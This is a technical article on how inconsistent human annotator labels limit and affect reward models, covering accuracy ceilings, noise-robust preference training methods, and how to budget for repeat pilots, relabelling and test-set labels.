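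In the third row, the reward model appears to match people, but its accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the two percentages come from different pairs.

A reward model's confidence is an unreliable guide to which pairs people find difficult. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. It was 1.34 points on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. On MultiPref, a large public reward model gave its preferred response an 84% chance on pairs that annotators agreed on and a 76% chance on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

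### Benchmarks with known answers

Wang and colleagues trained this model partly on the HelpSteer2-Preference data. It scored 94.1% on RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons in four categories, and was the highest-scoring of more than 140 models on the benchmark in October 2024. That score doesn't mean that it predicts people's preferences much better than the model in the row above.

| Category | What the model compares | Accuracy |
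|---|---|---|
| Chat | A good response and a bad one | 97.5% |
| Chat-Hard | A great response and a good one | 85.7% |
| Safety | Refusing an unsafe request and complying with it | 95.1% |
| Reasoning | A correct answer and an incorrect one | 98.1% |

If one response to a maths problem has the right answer and the other doesn't, the label doesn't depend on who is asked or when. Annotator inconsistency therefore doesn't limit a model's accuracy. The only limit comes from mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the preset answers are wrong, a model that always picks the better response will score 98%. The same applies to RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, wherever its answers are verified rather than voted on.

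Chat-Hard is closer to ordinary preference data because someone has to decide which response is great and which is merely good. The model's lower accuracy there may come from its mistakes, debatable labels or both.

Benchmarks that keep only the pairs on which annotators agreed have a high ceiling for a different reason. Suppose each annotator has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular response. Three annotators will be unanimous on 52% of pairs, and they will have chosen the popular response in about 98% of those. The ceiling on the filtered benchmark is therefore about 98%, although the ceiling for predicting one new label on the same pairs is still 80%. A reward model could score 95% on the benchmark but no more than 80% on new labels.

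### What a plateau at 70% to 75% can prove

Suppose a reward model reaches 75% accuracy on held-out human labels, and neither more data nor a larger model improves it. If the test set is large and hasn't leaked into the training data, this shows that the ceiling is at least about 75%, but it could be higher.

Agreement alone would prove that the model's 75% plateau was the ceiling only if the formula's upper limit were also 75%, which requires between-annotator agreement of 62.5% or less. For a plateau at 70%, agreement would have to be 58% or less. The labelers who compared summaries agreed 72% of the time, so a model that stopped at 75% on their labels could still have improved by up to 8 points.

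A model can also stop improving because it lacks information that the annotators have, or because its training labels came from people with different standards. A larger model wouldn't fix either problem. In Inoshita's study, a larger classifier had almost exactly the same error rate as the smaller ones, about 38.6%. Inoshita takes this as a sign that they had all reached the ceiling. But the classifiers may also share weaknesses if they learned from the same labels, and the estimates of the error floor were too uncertain to show whether they had reached it.

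Collecting several new labels for each test pair would be more informative, because the developers could then look only at the pairs on which all the new labels agree. A model at the ceiling should get nearly all of these right, since its errors are on pairs where people are unsure. The table shows three situations in which a model matches 75% of single labels.

| Situation | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy when five new labels agree |
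|---|---|---|
| Perfect model; each pair's popular response wins 75% of the time | 75% | almost 100% |
| Perfect model; people all agree on half the pairs and guess on the rest | 75% | 97% |
| People always agree; the model is wrong on a quarter of pairs | 75% | 75% |

If five different people gave the five labels, a high score on the unanimous pairs shows that the model is close to the pooled ceiling, but not whether it is close to the personalised one.

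## What inconsistent labels do to training

Inconsistent test labels limit a reward model's measured accuracy, but a model trained on inconsistent labels can still learn an annotator's usual answer on almost every pair if it has enough labels and the mistakes cancel out. If they don't cancel out, more labels can make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

### Flips that cancel out

Suppose an annotator departs from their usual answer with the same probability, η, on every pair. If η is 20%, then 80% of the labels favour the response they usually prefer, and Bradley-Terry training scores it about 1.4 points higher than the other. If η is 40%, the lead falls to 0.4, and at 50% it disappears. Below 50%, these flips shrink the lead without changing which response scores higher.

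Most pairs get only one label, so a reward model can't count votes on each pair and has to learn from what different pairs have in common. Suppose 500 pairs each contain one response with an arithmetic mistake, and the annotator usually prefers the other response. With an η of 20%, they will choose the response without the mistake about 400 times, which is plenty to reveal the pattern.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many labels are enough. Their learner has a list of N possible rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Consider a rule that is wrong on a share d of items. It disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

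disagreement = d × (1 − η) + (1 − d) × η = η + d × (1 − 2η)

For the correct rule, d is zero, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. Without noise, a rule that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the correct rule disagrees with none. When η is 20%, these rates rise to 26% and 20%, so the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6.

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows in proportion to

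1 / (1 − 2η)²

which is about 2.8 when η is 20%. This describes how the requirement grows with noise, but it doesn't give an exact price. In the full bound, a learner that wants an error rate of at most ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, needs this many labels:

2 × ln(2N / δ) / (ε² × (1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 rules, an error rate of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, the bound is about 2,100 labels when η is zero and 5,900 when η is 20%. The bound is far from tight. A separate argument shows that about 100 labels are enough when there is no noise, and Laird had already calculated a better bound.

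### The value of a noisy label

If η is the same on every pair, self-agreement is (1 − η)² + η², and so

2C − 1 = 1 − 4η + 4η² = (1 − 2η)²

A repeat test therefore gives a rough value for each label.

| Self-agreement | η | Value compared with a noiseless label | Labels that replace one noiseless label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 68% | 20% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 11% | 60% | 1.7 |
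| 90% | 5% | 80% | 1.3 |

The second row matches the three-day chatbot test, whose 95% interval of 57% to 78% corresponds to a value from 14% to 56%. The value also depends on the measure used. In information theory, which measures how much a noisy signal reduces uncertainty, a label with an η of 20% carries 28% as much information as a noiseless one.

If η varies between pairs, the average of (1 − 2η)² is still 2C − 1, but the average can be misleading. In the earlier example, the annotator is certain about 36% of pairs and guesses on the rest. Labels have full value on the pairs the annotator is certain about and none on the others, where extra labels can't reveal a usual answer because the annotator doesn't have one.

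### Experiments with known errors

To test how errors affect training, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They had a smaller language model write pairs of responses, then labelled the pairs according to those scores, with 5% to 50% of the labels wrong. They trained the smaller model on these labels with direct preference optimization. The smaller model's win rate is how often the reward model preferred its new responses to those it wrote before this training.

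When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the scaling, because the number of labels stayed the same. Going from 10% to 20% errors reduces the value of a label by a little under half, while going from 35% to 45% reduces it by eight-ninths. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse.

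Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of labeling error: random reversals, mistakes that were more likely on close pairs, and mistakes that came from misjudging each response's quality. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. This is surprising because mistakes on close pairs should matter less. But on the summaries, the researchers could reach high error rates only by making their simulated annotator very unreliable. When mistakes were more likely on close pairs and the overall error rate was 5%, the annotator almost always got a pair right if its scores were two points apart. When the error rate was 40%, it got such a pair right only 63% of the time. At low error rates, none of the three did much harm, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

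Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also simulated annotators who make more mistakes on close pairs:

chance of choosing the better response = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in score))

The researchers tried six values of β, which produced label error rates from 5% to 38%, and used 40,000 labels each time. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and they checked its picks against the true scores. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, better results came from classifiers that take a single response as input and predict whether it won.

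The error rate in this simulation depends on the responses as much as on the annotators. If the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed, and its standard deviation times β equals 1, annotators choose the better response 67.5% of the time. Doubling either β or the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%. Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts widened the differences in quality and improved the reward models. Such comparisons might be harder for people than for the simulated annotators, since it isn't obvious how to compare a good poem with good tax advice.

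Other researchers reverse labels in existing datasets, which already contain mistakes, so even their condition with no added reversals is noisy. Suppose that 20% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher reverses 20% of all the labels at random. Some reversals correct a mistake, so 32% of the labels end up wrong, and the value of each label falls from 36% to 13% of that of a noiseless label.

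### Training methods that allow for errors

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early paper on learning from human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by luck, so the assumed error rate is 5% even when one option is far better. If a reward model scores the rejected response 10 points higher than the chosen one, ordinary training gives it a penalty of 10. Under their assumption, the penalty can't exceed about 3, which limits the influence of a single misclick.

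Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the penalty itself. If ε is the share of labels that are randomly reversed, the corrected penalty is

((1 − ε) × penalty for the label − ε × penalty for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the penalty the model would have received without the reversals. Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the second term instead of subtracting it and leaves out the division. For example, annotators might favour response A 75% of the time, and random reversals might reduce this to 65%.

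| Training method | Probability it learns for A | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 0.6 |
| Label smoothing | 59% | 0.4 |
| Corrected penalty | 75% | 1.1 |

All three methods still favour A. Label smoothing moves the estimate further from 75%, but it can help in practice by stopping a model from becoming too confident about labels it has memorised. The corrected penalty doesn't prevent this overconfidence, because a model that memorises every label can keep lowering the penalty by widening the gap between the scores without limit.

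The correction also magnifies chance differences between labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the trained model's shortfall in reward that is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Matching the bound for noise-free labels therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same scaling as before. Their proof uses a simplified language model and assumes that ε is known and the same for every pair. In practice, they choose ε by testing several values.

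A developer shouldn't simply set ε to the η from a repeat test. In Chowdhury and colleagues' model, an annotator who picks A 75% of the time gives clean labels, and ε covers only additional reversals. A repeat test can't separate those reversals from the annotator's ordinary variation. If self-agreement is 68% because annotators are undecided, the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for the flips, and setting ε to 20% would exaggerate the annotators' preferences.

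Newer methods try to assess each pair separately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single error rate with one that depends on the pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026) weighs the chances that a label is correct, reversed or really a tie. Its researchers reversed 5% to 30% of the training labels for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and their method beat the others they tried at every rate. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports a similar test with safety data, in which its own method also did best. Every method got worse as reversals rose from 0% to 30%, and those that apply one correction to all labels only slowed the decline.

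These methods need assumptions that can't be confirmed from the labels. If 60% of the labels on some kind of pair favour A, annotators might prefer A slightly and make no mistakes, or they might always prefer A and give the wrong label 40% of the time.

### Flips that don't cancel out

Averaging can fail even if most labels are right. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, a and b, that should both get a positive label. Item a comes up 10% of the time, and 60% of its labels are wrong. Item b makes up the rest, and 48% of its labels are wrong. The correct rule disagrees with every wrong label, or 49.2% of the total. But a rule that calls a negative and b positive disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner with enough data will pick that rule and always mislabel a.

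The same could happen if annotators usually miss factual mistakes in long, confident answers. A reward model would learn to prefer those answers, and more labels from the same annotators wouldn't help.

Even error rates below 50% on every kind of pair can cause a model to learn the wrong preference if it is too simple to treat each kind separately. Suppose a model can learn to favour either the warmer response or the more accurate one. The warmer response is better in 60% of pairs, and the more accurate one is better in the other 40%. Annotators make no mistakes on the second group but are wrong 40% of the time on the first. Favouring warmth then matches 36% of the labels, while favouring accuracy matches 64%. The model will learn to favour accuracy, although the warmer response is better in most pairs.

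*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random reversals with reversals that favour shorter responses. When the length-based reversals reached 20%, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary direct preference optimization. In the *CompassDPO* experiment, where reversals were random, Dr. DPO was the strongest of the existing methods. The two experiments used different data, but together they suggest that a method's success against random reversals is a poor guide to how it will handle a shared bias.

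Differences between annotators do little damage if everyone labels a random selection of pairs, because the careless annotators' mistakes are spread evenly. But if those annotators label all the medical questions, their mistakes will be concentrated there. Mistakes also won't cancel out if less consistent annotators tend to be more lenient about harm, as Ghafouri and colleagues reported.

Position bias doesn't cancel out either unless developers randomise the sides. Suppose an annotator picks the left response without reading on 20% of pairs and judges the rest correctly. If a new model's responses always appear on the left, the annotator wrongly prefers them in 20% of the pairs where they are worse and never makes the opposite mistake.

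### What flips reveal about the strength of a preference

Perfectly consistent annotators would leave out some useful information. If they always choose A over B and B over C, their labels show the order of the three responses but not how far apart they are. If they instead choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A 1.1 points ahead of B and B 2.9 points ahead of C.

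Measuring each pair's choice probability directly would be expensive. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 35 labels if the probability is 90% and 97 if it is 50%. A reward model can estimate it with far fewer labels per pair by learning from similar pairs.

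To check whether such estimates are meaningful, Lin and colleagues sorted 512 pairs by the difference between a reward model's scores and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40% of pairs in the fifth with the smallest differences, and on more than half in the fifth with the largest. It was therefore more consistent when the scores were further apart, although people may be inconsistent on different pairs.

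Mistakes on close pairs should also do less harm. The table shows how many points a developer loses on average by trusting one label, first if errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula and then if 20% of labels are wrong for every kind of pair.

| Difference in score | Chance of error under Bradley-Terry | Average loss under Bradley-Terry | Average loss with 20% errors everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
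| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.80 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators make the most mistakes on pairs of similar quality, where choosing the wrong response matters least. Random misclicks do much more harm because they also affect pairs with a large difference in quality.

A model may also learn little from close pairs. When Sun and colleagues trained reward models only on the two middle-ranked responses out of ten to each prompt, the models often failed to pick better responses. Gao and colleagues got better results by dropping pairs on which the better response had less than an 80% chance of winning, even though this removed more than half the data. Dropping these pairs helped when labeling mistakes depended on the difference in quality, but not when labels were reversed at random. They calculated the chances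 from the scores they had defined as the truth, which a developer wouldn't have.

Without the true scores, a developer can use a reward model's own scores to look for bad labels, but this is riskier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the models gave a higher average score to the response the annotator had rejected. One annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test.

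The researchers then trained new models on different parts of the data. A model trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest scores for the annotator's choice did worse than guessing on held-out labels. A model trained on the next 20% did no better than guessing. Reversing or smoothing the labels in the lowest group improved the results.

Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but the method can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference. If the ten models had all learned to favour long responses, they would also flag the labels of an annotator who sensibly preferred shorter ones. Reversing those labels would strengthen the models' bias.

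Small errors on close pairs can also add up if they all favour the same quality. A slight preference for length, repeated over thousands of these pairs, could change how a chatbot writes. And some pairs look close only because people have strong, opposite preferences.

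## Deciding whether to collect more annotations

Before buying more labels, a developer needs to know how much more accurate the reward model could become, and how much of that improvement more labels would bring. A small pilot in which annotators repeat earlier judgements gives a rough estimate of the possible improvement. Retraining the model on parts of the existing data usually gives a better estimate of how much additional labels would contribute.

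### The repeat pilot

The developer picks pairs at random from the dataset and shows them again to the people who labelled them. The repeats should appear among new pairs, in the usual interface and with the same tie option, and annotators shouldn't know which pairs are repeats. A gap of several days to two weeks gives them time to forget most of their answers.

Half of the repeated comparisons can show the two responses in swapped positions. If annotators are clearly less consistent on those, they are partly choosing a position instead of a response. With 200 repeats in each half, though, only a difference of about 9 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

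If self-agreement is 68%, 400 independent repeats measure it to within about 4.6 percentage points. Repeats by the same person aren't fully independent, so the table assumes, as with the three-day chatbot test, that differences between people account for a tenth of the variation.

| Annotators | Repeats each | Equivalent independent repeats | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 308 | ±5.2 points |
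| 40 | 10 | 211 | ±6.3 points |
| 20 | 20 | 138 | ±7.8 points |

Spreading repeated items over many annotators gives the most precise estimate of their average self-consistency but reveals little about any one annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which suits a developer who wants to find unreliable individuals. That developer has to pay for more repeats or accept a less precise average.

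A second person should also judge each of the 400 pairs, to give the range for a pooled model. The two sets of labels require 800 judgements in total, which is few compared with a purchase of tens of thousands.

### When the range is too wide to decide

A hypothetical developer has 40 annotators repeat ten labels each and finds that they agree with themselves 68% of the time. The reward model matches 74% of their new labels. By the earlier formula, the accuracy ceiling is between 68% and 80%, and the pilot's margin of error widens this to between 62% and 85%. If the test set is large, the model's score rules out a ceiling below about 74%. The model could therefore have between 0 and 11 points of room to improve.

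A larger pilot wouldn't settle whether to collect more annotations, because even with unlimited repeats, self-agreement of 68% would leave the ceiling anywhere from 74% to 80%. The range is more useful when the model's score is near one end. A model at 62% would have at least 6 points to gain, apart from sampling error. If self-agreement were 62% instead of 68%, a model at 74% would have less than one point left to gain.

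A learning curve can help when the range doesn't. The developer retrains the model on an eighth, a quarter and half of the data and scores each version on the same held-out labels. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 70.3% | |
| 10,000 | 72.0% | 1.7 points |
| 20,000 | 73.2% | 1.2 points |
| 40,000 | 74.0% | 0.8 points |

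A common formula for such curves is

accuracy = a − b / nᶜ

where n is the number of labels and a is the level at which the curve flattens out. With c = 0.5, each doubling brings about 71% of the previous gain. The next one would add 0.6 points, and the curve would flatten at 76%. But measurement error also leaves room for a slower decline, in which each doubling brings 80% of the previous gain. In that case the next doubling would add 0.7 points and the curve would flatten at about 77%. The two versions nearly agree about the next purchase, which is the one the developer has to decide on.

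At a dollar a label, the developer would pay $40,000 for a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 points. If the label error rate η is 20% on every pair, a 0.6-point gain measured against single labels is a 1-point gain measured against the annotators' usual answers.

The curve may flatten below the accuracy ceiling. The forecast also assumes that the new labels resemble the old ones, so it can't predict the effect of adding medical questions to a dataset that had none.

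### Four ways to spend the money

Suppose the developer has 10,000 pairs with one label each and can afford 10,000 more labels. The table shows the value of each option for buying them, measured in noiseless labels, using the earlier result that each label is worth (1 − 2η)² noiseless labels. The values assume that η is 20% on every pair, that annotators share usual answers and that new pairs cost nothing to prepare.

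| Purchase | Value added, in noiseless labels |
|---|---|
| One label on each of 10,000 new pairs | 3,600 |
| A second person's label on each old pair | 1,700 |
| The same person's second label on each old pair | At most 1,700 |
| One label on each of 10,000 new pairs, with a better task | 4,800 |

Labeling an old pair a second time is less than half as useful as labeling a new pair. The two labels agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong in only about 6% of cases. On the other 32% of pairs, they contradict each other, and the developer knows less than after one label.

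The last row is for a redesigned task, which we assume raises self-agreement from 68% to 74%. Each label is then a third more informative, so the redesign saves money if it raises the price of a label by less than a third. Translation judges gained about that much by ranking outputs instead of scoring them, but no study has shown that a redesign does the same for chatbot preferences without narrowing the question annotators are asked.

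#### One label or three

A developer starting from nothing faces a similar choice. With 10,000 labels and an η of 20%, single labels on 10,000 pairs are worth about 3,600 noiseless labels. The alternative is to collect three independent labels on each of 3,333 pairs and keep the majority. The majority is right when at least two of the three labels are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The majority label is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, so each one is worth about 63% of a noiseless label. The 3,333 majority labels are together worth about 2,090 noiseless ones, well below 3,600.

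The cost of preparing pairs changes the comparison. If preparing a pair costs as much as c labels, the total cost, measured in labels, is 1 + c for a singly labelled pair and 3 + c for a triply labelled one. Triple labelling is more cost-effective when c exceeds the value in the last column.

| η | Value of one label | Value of a majority of three | Triple labelling wins if a pair costs more than |
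|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 89% | 4.1 labels |
| 20% | 36% | 63% | 1.7 labels |
| 30% | 16% | 32% | 1.0 label |
| 40% | 4% | 9% | 0.7 labels |

Preparation means work done once per pair, such as writing the prompt and generating the responses. It doesn't include reading the responses, since every new annotator has to do that. For ordinary chatbot questions, preparation is probably much cheaper than labelling, so collecting one label per pair should be better. Preparing a pair could easily cost more than 1.7 times as much as a label if a doctor has to write the prompt or an AI agent has to work for hours to produce each response.

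A developer who records how the votes split, not just the majority label, does slightly better. The majority is wrong only 1.5% of the time when all three labels agree, but 20% of the time when they split two to one, the same error rate as a single label. Weighting the pairs by these error rates raises the total from 2,090 to about 2,200, and triple labelling is then the better choice at 1.4 labels per pair.

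This all assumes that η is the same for every pair. If annotators are certain about 36% of pairs and guess on the rest, single labels are still worth 3,600, but the triple labels are worth only 1,200, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess.

### Asking one person repeatedly

The table of purchases allowed that a repeat from the same person might be as good as a label from someone new. This is true only if everyone has the same usual answers. Suppose the developer wants to estimate q, the share of answers that would favour response A across all annotators, and collects K labels from each of J people. If the people are a random sample and their answers are independent, the average of the labels has a variance of

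V / J + W / (J × K)

V is the variance between people's choice probabilities, and W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is one person's choice probability, so W measures how much people waver on average. Repeating the question to the same people reduces the part of the estimate's variance that comes from W. Only adding people can reduce the part that comes from V, so with one annotator the variance never falls below V, however often that person answers.

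In the German and English hate speech study, annotators changed 25.5% of their own labels and two annotators disagreed on 35.8%, so realistic values are about 0.13 for W and 0.05 for V.

| Labels per text | All from one person | Each from a different person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.018 |

Ten labels from one person are slightly less informative about the group than three labels from three people. Repeated labels from the same person help at first, though less than the table suggests if people remember their earlier answers.

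The developer of a personalised model wants to predict the person's standing view, so V isn't an error. The only way to check a particular label is then to have the same person label that pair again. For training, a label from that person on a new pair will usually add more than a repeat.

If the aim is an accurate average for each item, an old formula gives the number of people to ask. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses it to plan how many people should rate each drawing. If single ratings by different people correlate at ρ, then

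reliability of the average of k ratings = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A reliability of 1 means the averages contain no noise. In a collection of human-rated drawings, ρ was 0.39 for creativity, so five people per drawing are enough to reach the target of 0.75. For preference labels with randomised sides, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the between-annotator agreement. People who compared summaries agreed 72% of the time, so ρ is 0.44 and each pair needs four people.

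Those five ratings must come from five different people. The correlation counts differences in raters' strictness as error, and five ratings by one strict person would all be too low by about the same amount.

### Relabelling for training

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared adding new examples with adding labels to existing ones on 12 datasets. They reversed some of the true labels at random, trained decision trees on the results and scored the trees against the true labels. On a mushroom dataset with 40% of labels wrong and 100 starting examples, extra labels for those examples improved accuracy more than new examples did, even though the new examples were free. With 20% of labels wrong and 50 starting examples, new examples improved accuracy more.

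The first result contradicts the table above, where triple labelling is never better if pairs are free. The table measures the information in the labels, but not how well a particular learning method uses it. A decision tree can keep splitting until it fits individual wrong labels, so it may do better with fewer, cleaner examples. The mushroom task is also easy enough that a tree learns most of it from 100 correctly labelled examples, so more examples add little.

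When preparing an example cost as much as three labels, the results matched the arithmetic. With 40% of labels wrong, majority votes of five labels beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found a similar pattern after adding controlled noise to a collection of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became more important than finding new ones.

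Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a different conclusion by using the annotators' identities. They trained a model on single labels, then compared each annotator's labels with the model's predictions. Annotators who often disagreed with the model were probably careless, so the next round of training gave their labels less weight. The method needs many labels from each annotator but only one label per example.

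Khetan and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget, labelling each example once is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. An η of 20% falls just short of this threshold, but the proof doesn't show that relabelling is better below it. In one of their experiments with photographs in ten categories, only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the others guessed, so about 28% of the labels were right, yet single labels were still best. Single labels were also best with a budget of 35,000 real annotations from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers had marked objects.

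The training method explains much of the conflict. When Khetan and colleagues used an older method that estimates workers' reliability only by comparing their labels with one another's, accuracy improved as the number of labels per example rose from one to five. With one label per example, that method can't estimate reliability because there are no overlapping labels to compare.

A developer who keeps annotator identities could use the same method to train a reward model, but it is riskier with preferences. Khetan and colleagues assume that every photograph has a true label, whereas an annotator who disagrees with a reward model may just have unusual tastes.

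There is less evidence on language models. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman, which found that single labels on more examples worked better for training modern language models at realistic noise levels. That study seems a better guide to reward models than Sheng and colleagues' decision trees, since most reward models are modified language models.

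### Labels for a test set

Training can average out labeling mistakes across similar pairs, but a test score treats every label as correct, so random errors make it misleading. This matters less if the developer only wants to compare two models, because random errors don't usually change which one scores higher.

#### Ranking two models

Dorner and Hardt studied how to divide a fixed number of labels among items to have the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. They proved that one label per item is best when the budget is large enough. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was consistently best. They named reward modelling as a leading example of the two-way choices their result covers.

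Suppose one model is right on 80% of pairs and another on 75%, with independent mistakes. If η is 20%, each label gives the better model an average advantage of

(1 − 2η) × 5 points = 3 points

Taking the majority of three labels per pair raises the better model's advantage to about 4 points, an increase of 32%. But the same number of labels then covers only a third as many pairs, which makes chance differences √3 times as large, an increase of 73%. With 900 labels, the better model wins about 94% of the time with one label per pair and 88% with three, counting a tie as half a win. A majority of three can never increase the advantage by more than 50%, so it can't make up for the lost pairs.

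*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with simulated repeats of human evaluations. Studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with half as many documents and two ratings each.

One of the exceptions Dorner and Hardt list matters for preference labels. The result can fail if annotators make more mistakes on the pairs that the better model gets right. Suppose only the better model is right on 12% of pairs, and only the worse model is right on 8%. Suppose also that annotators and the worse model both favor long responses, so labels are right on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second.

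| Labels per pair | Share of pairs the better model wins | Share of pairs the worse model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 9.9% |

With one label per pair, adding more pairs to the test only makes the wrong result more certain. With five labels per pair, the better model comes out narrowly ahead. But if most annotators preferred the longer response on those pairs, no number of labels per pair would help.

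#### Measuring the spread of opinion

Research at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated tests with up to 50,000 labels and between one and 500 people per item. Each test compared a simulated model that answered as people do with a slightly distorted copy. The researchers looked for the smallest test, measured in total labels, that could reliably tell the two apart. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest test almost always used more than ten people per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that using fewer items with more responses each could reduce the total number of labels needed.

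Much of the conflict comes from what the tests measure. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the 2025 work, that more items are generally better for scoring accuracy against the majority vote, while more people per item are better for scoring how closely a model's whole range of answers matches people's. A single label can show which response someone chose, but not whether the population is split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

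Unlike reward models, the simulated models also gave as many answers per item as there were people, so adding people added model answers too. A reward model normally gives a pair of responses the same scores every time, so scoring the pair again adds no information. Some of the advantage of large groups in these simulations would therefore disappear in a test of a reward model.

#### Keeping track of who answered

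Earlier simulations treated each label as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead resampled real labels in ways that kept each person's answers together. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably distinguished a model from a copy with 30% of its answers randomly altered, and the number of people per item that worked best at that budget. "Distribution error" is the average gap between the share of people who gave each label and the share of model answers that gave it.

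| Dataset | Tracks people across items? | Accuracy | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | No | 500 labels, 1 person | 500 labels, 9 people |
| Toxic comments | Yes | 2,500 labels, 1 person | 1,000 labels, 20 people |
| Chatbot safety | No | 5,000 labels, 40 people | 1,000 labels, 40 people |
| Chatbot safety | Yes | 5,000 labels, 40 people | 1,000 labels, 100 people |

In the toxic comment data, the same people labelled whole batches of 20 comments. Accounting for who gave each label multiplied the annotation budget needed for accuracy by five, although one person per item was still best. The budget grows for the same reason that applied to the pilot's margin of error. If a strict annotator labels 20 comments, all 20 labels reflect that strictness, so they carry less information than labels from 20 people. A developer who ignores this will think a test is more conclusive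 than it is.

The chatbot safety results don't fit the simple rule, because accuracy also worked best with 40 people per item. Repeated answers from the simulated models may be part of the reason. In the version that tracks people, everyone also labels every item, so with one person per item, a single person would label the whole test set, whereas Dorner and Hardt's result assumes that each label comes from a newly drawn annotator.

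For a reward model test, then, the developer should label most pairs once, spread the work over many people and record who gave each label. The pilot already supplies a few hundred pairs with repeated labels, which is enough to estimate how far noise lowers the scores. Dorner and Hardt also recommend starting with several labels on a small sample to find out where people disagree.

### When to stop

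The developer can buy the 40,000 labels in batches, refit the learning curve after each batch, and stop when the forecast gain no longer justifies the price. Each refit has to include all the batches so far, because the latest change in accuracy is a poor reason to stop or continue. In the earlier example, the next 10,000 labels would add about 0.2 points, which random variation could easily hide.

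Confirming even the 0.6-point gain from a full doubling takes a large test. If the old and new models choose different responses on 10% of pairs, the test needs about 11,000 pairs to bring the margin of error down to the size of the gain. The developer only needs to label the roughly 1,100 pairs on which the models differ, because a label on any other pair affects both scores equally. These labels are enough to measure the difference in accuracy between the models, but not the accuracy of either one.

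The developer may be able to stop sooner. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) studies rules that end a comparison once the remaining labels can't change the winner. Suppose two models differ on 120 pairs, and after 90 labels one leads by 61 to 29. Its lead of 32 is larger than the 30 labels left, so it has won on this test set. It might not win on new pairs, though, because the final count could still be as close as 61 to 59, and with 120 labels any lead below about 22 could easily be luck.

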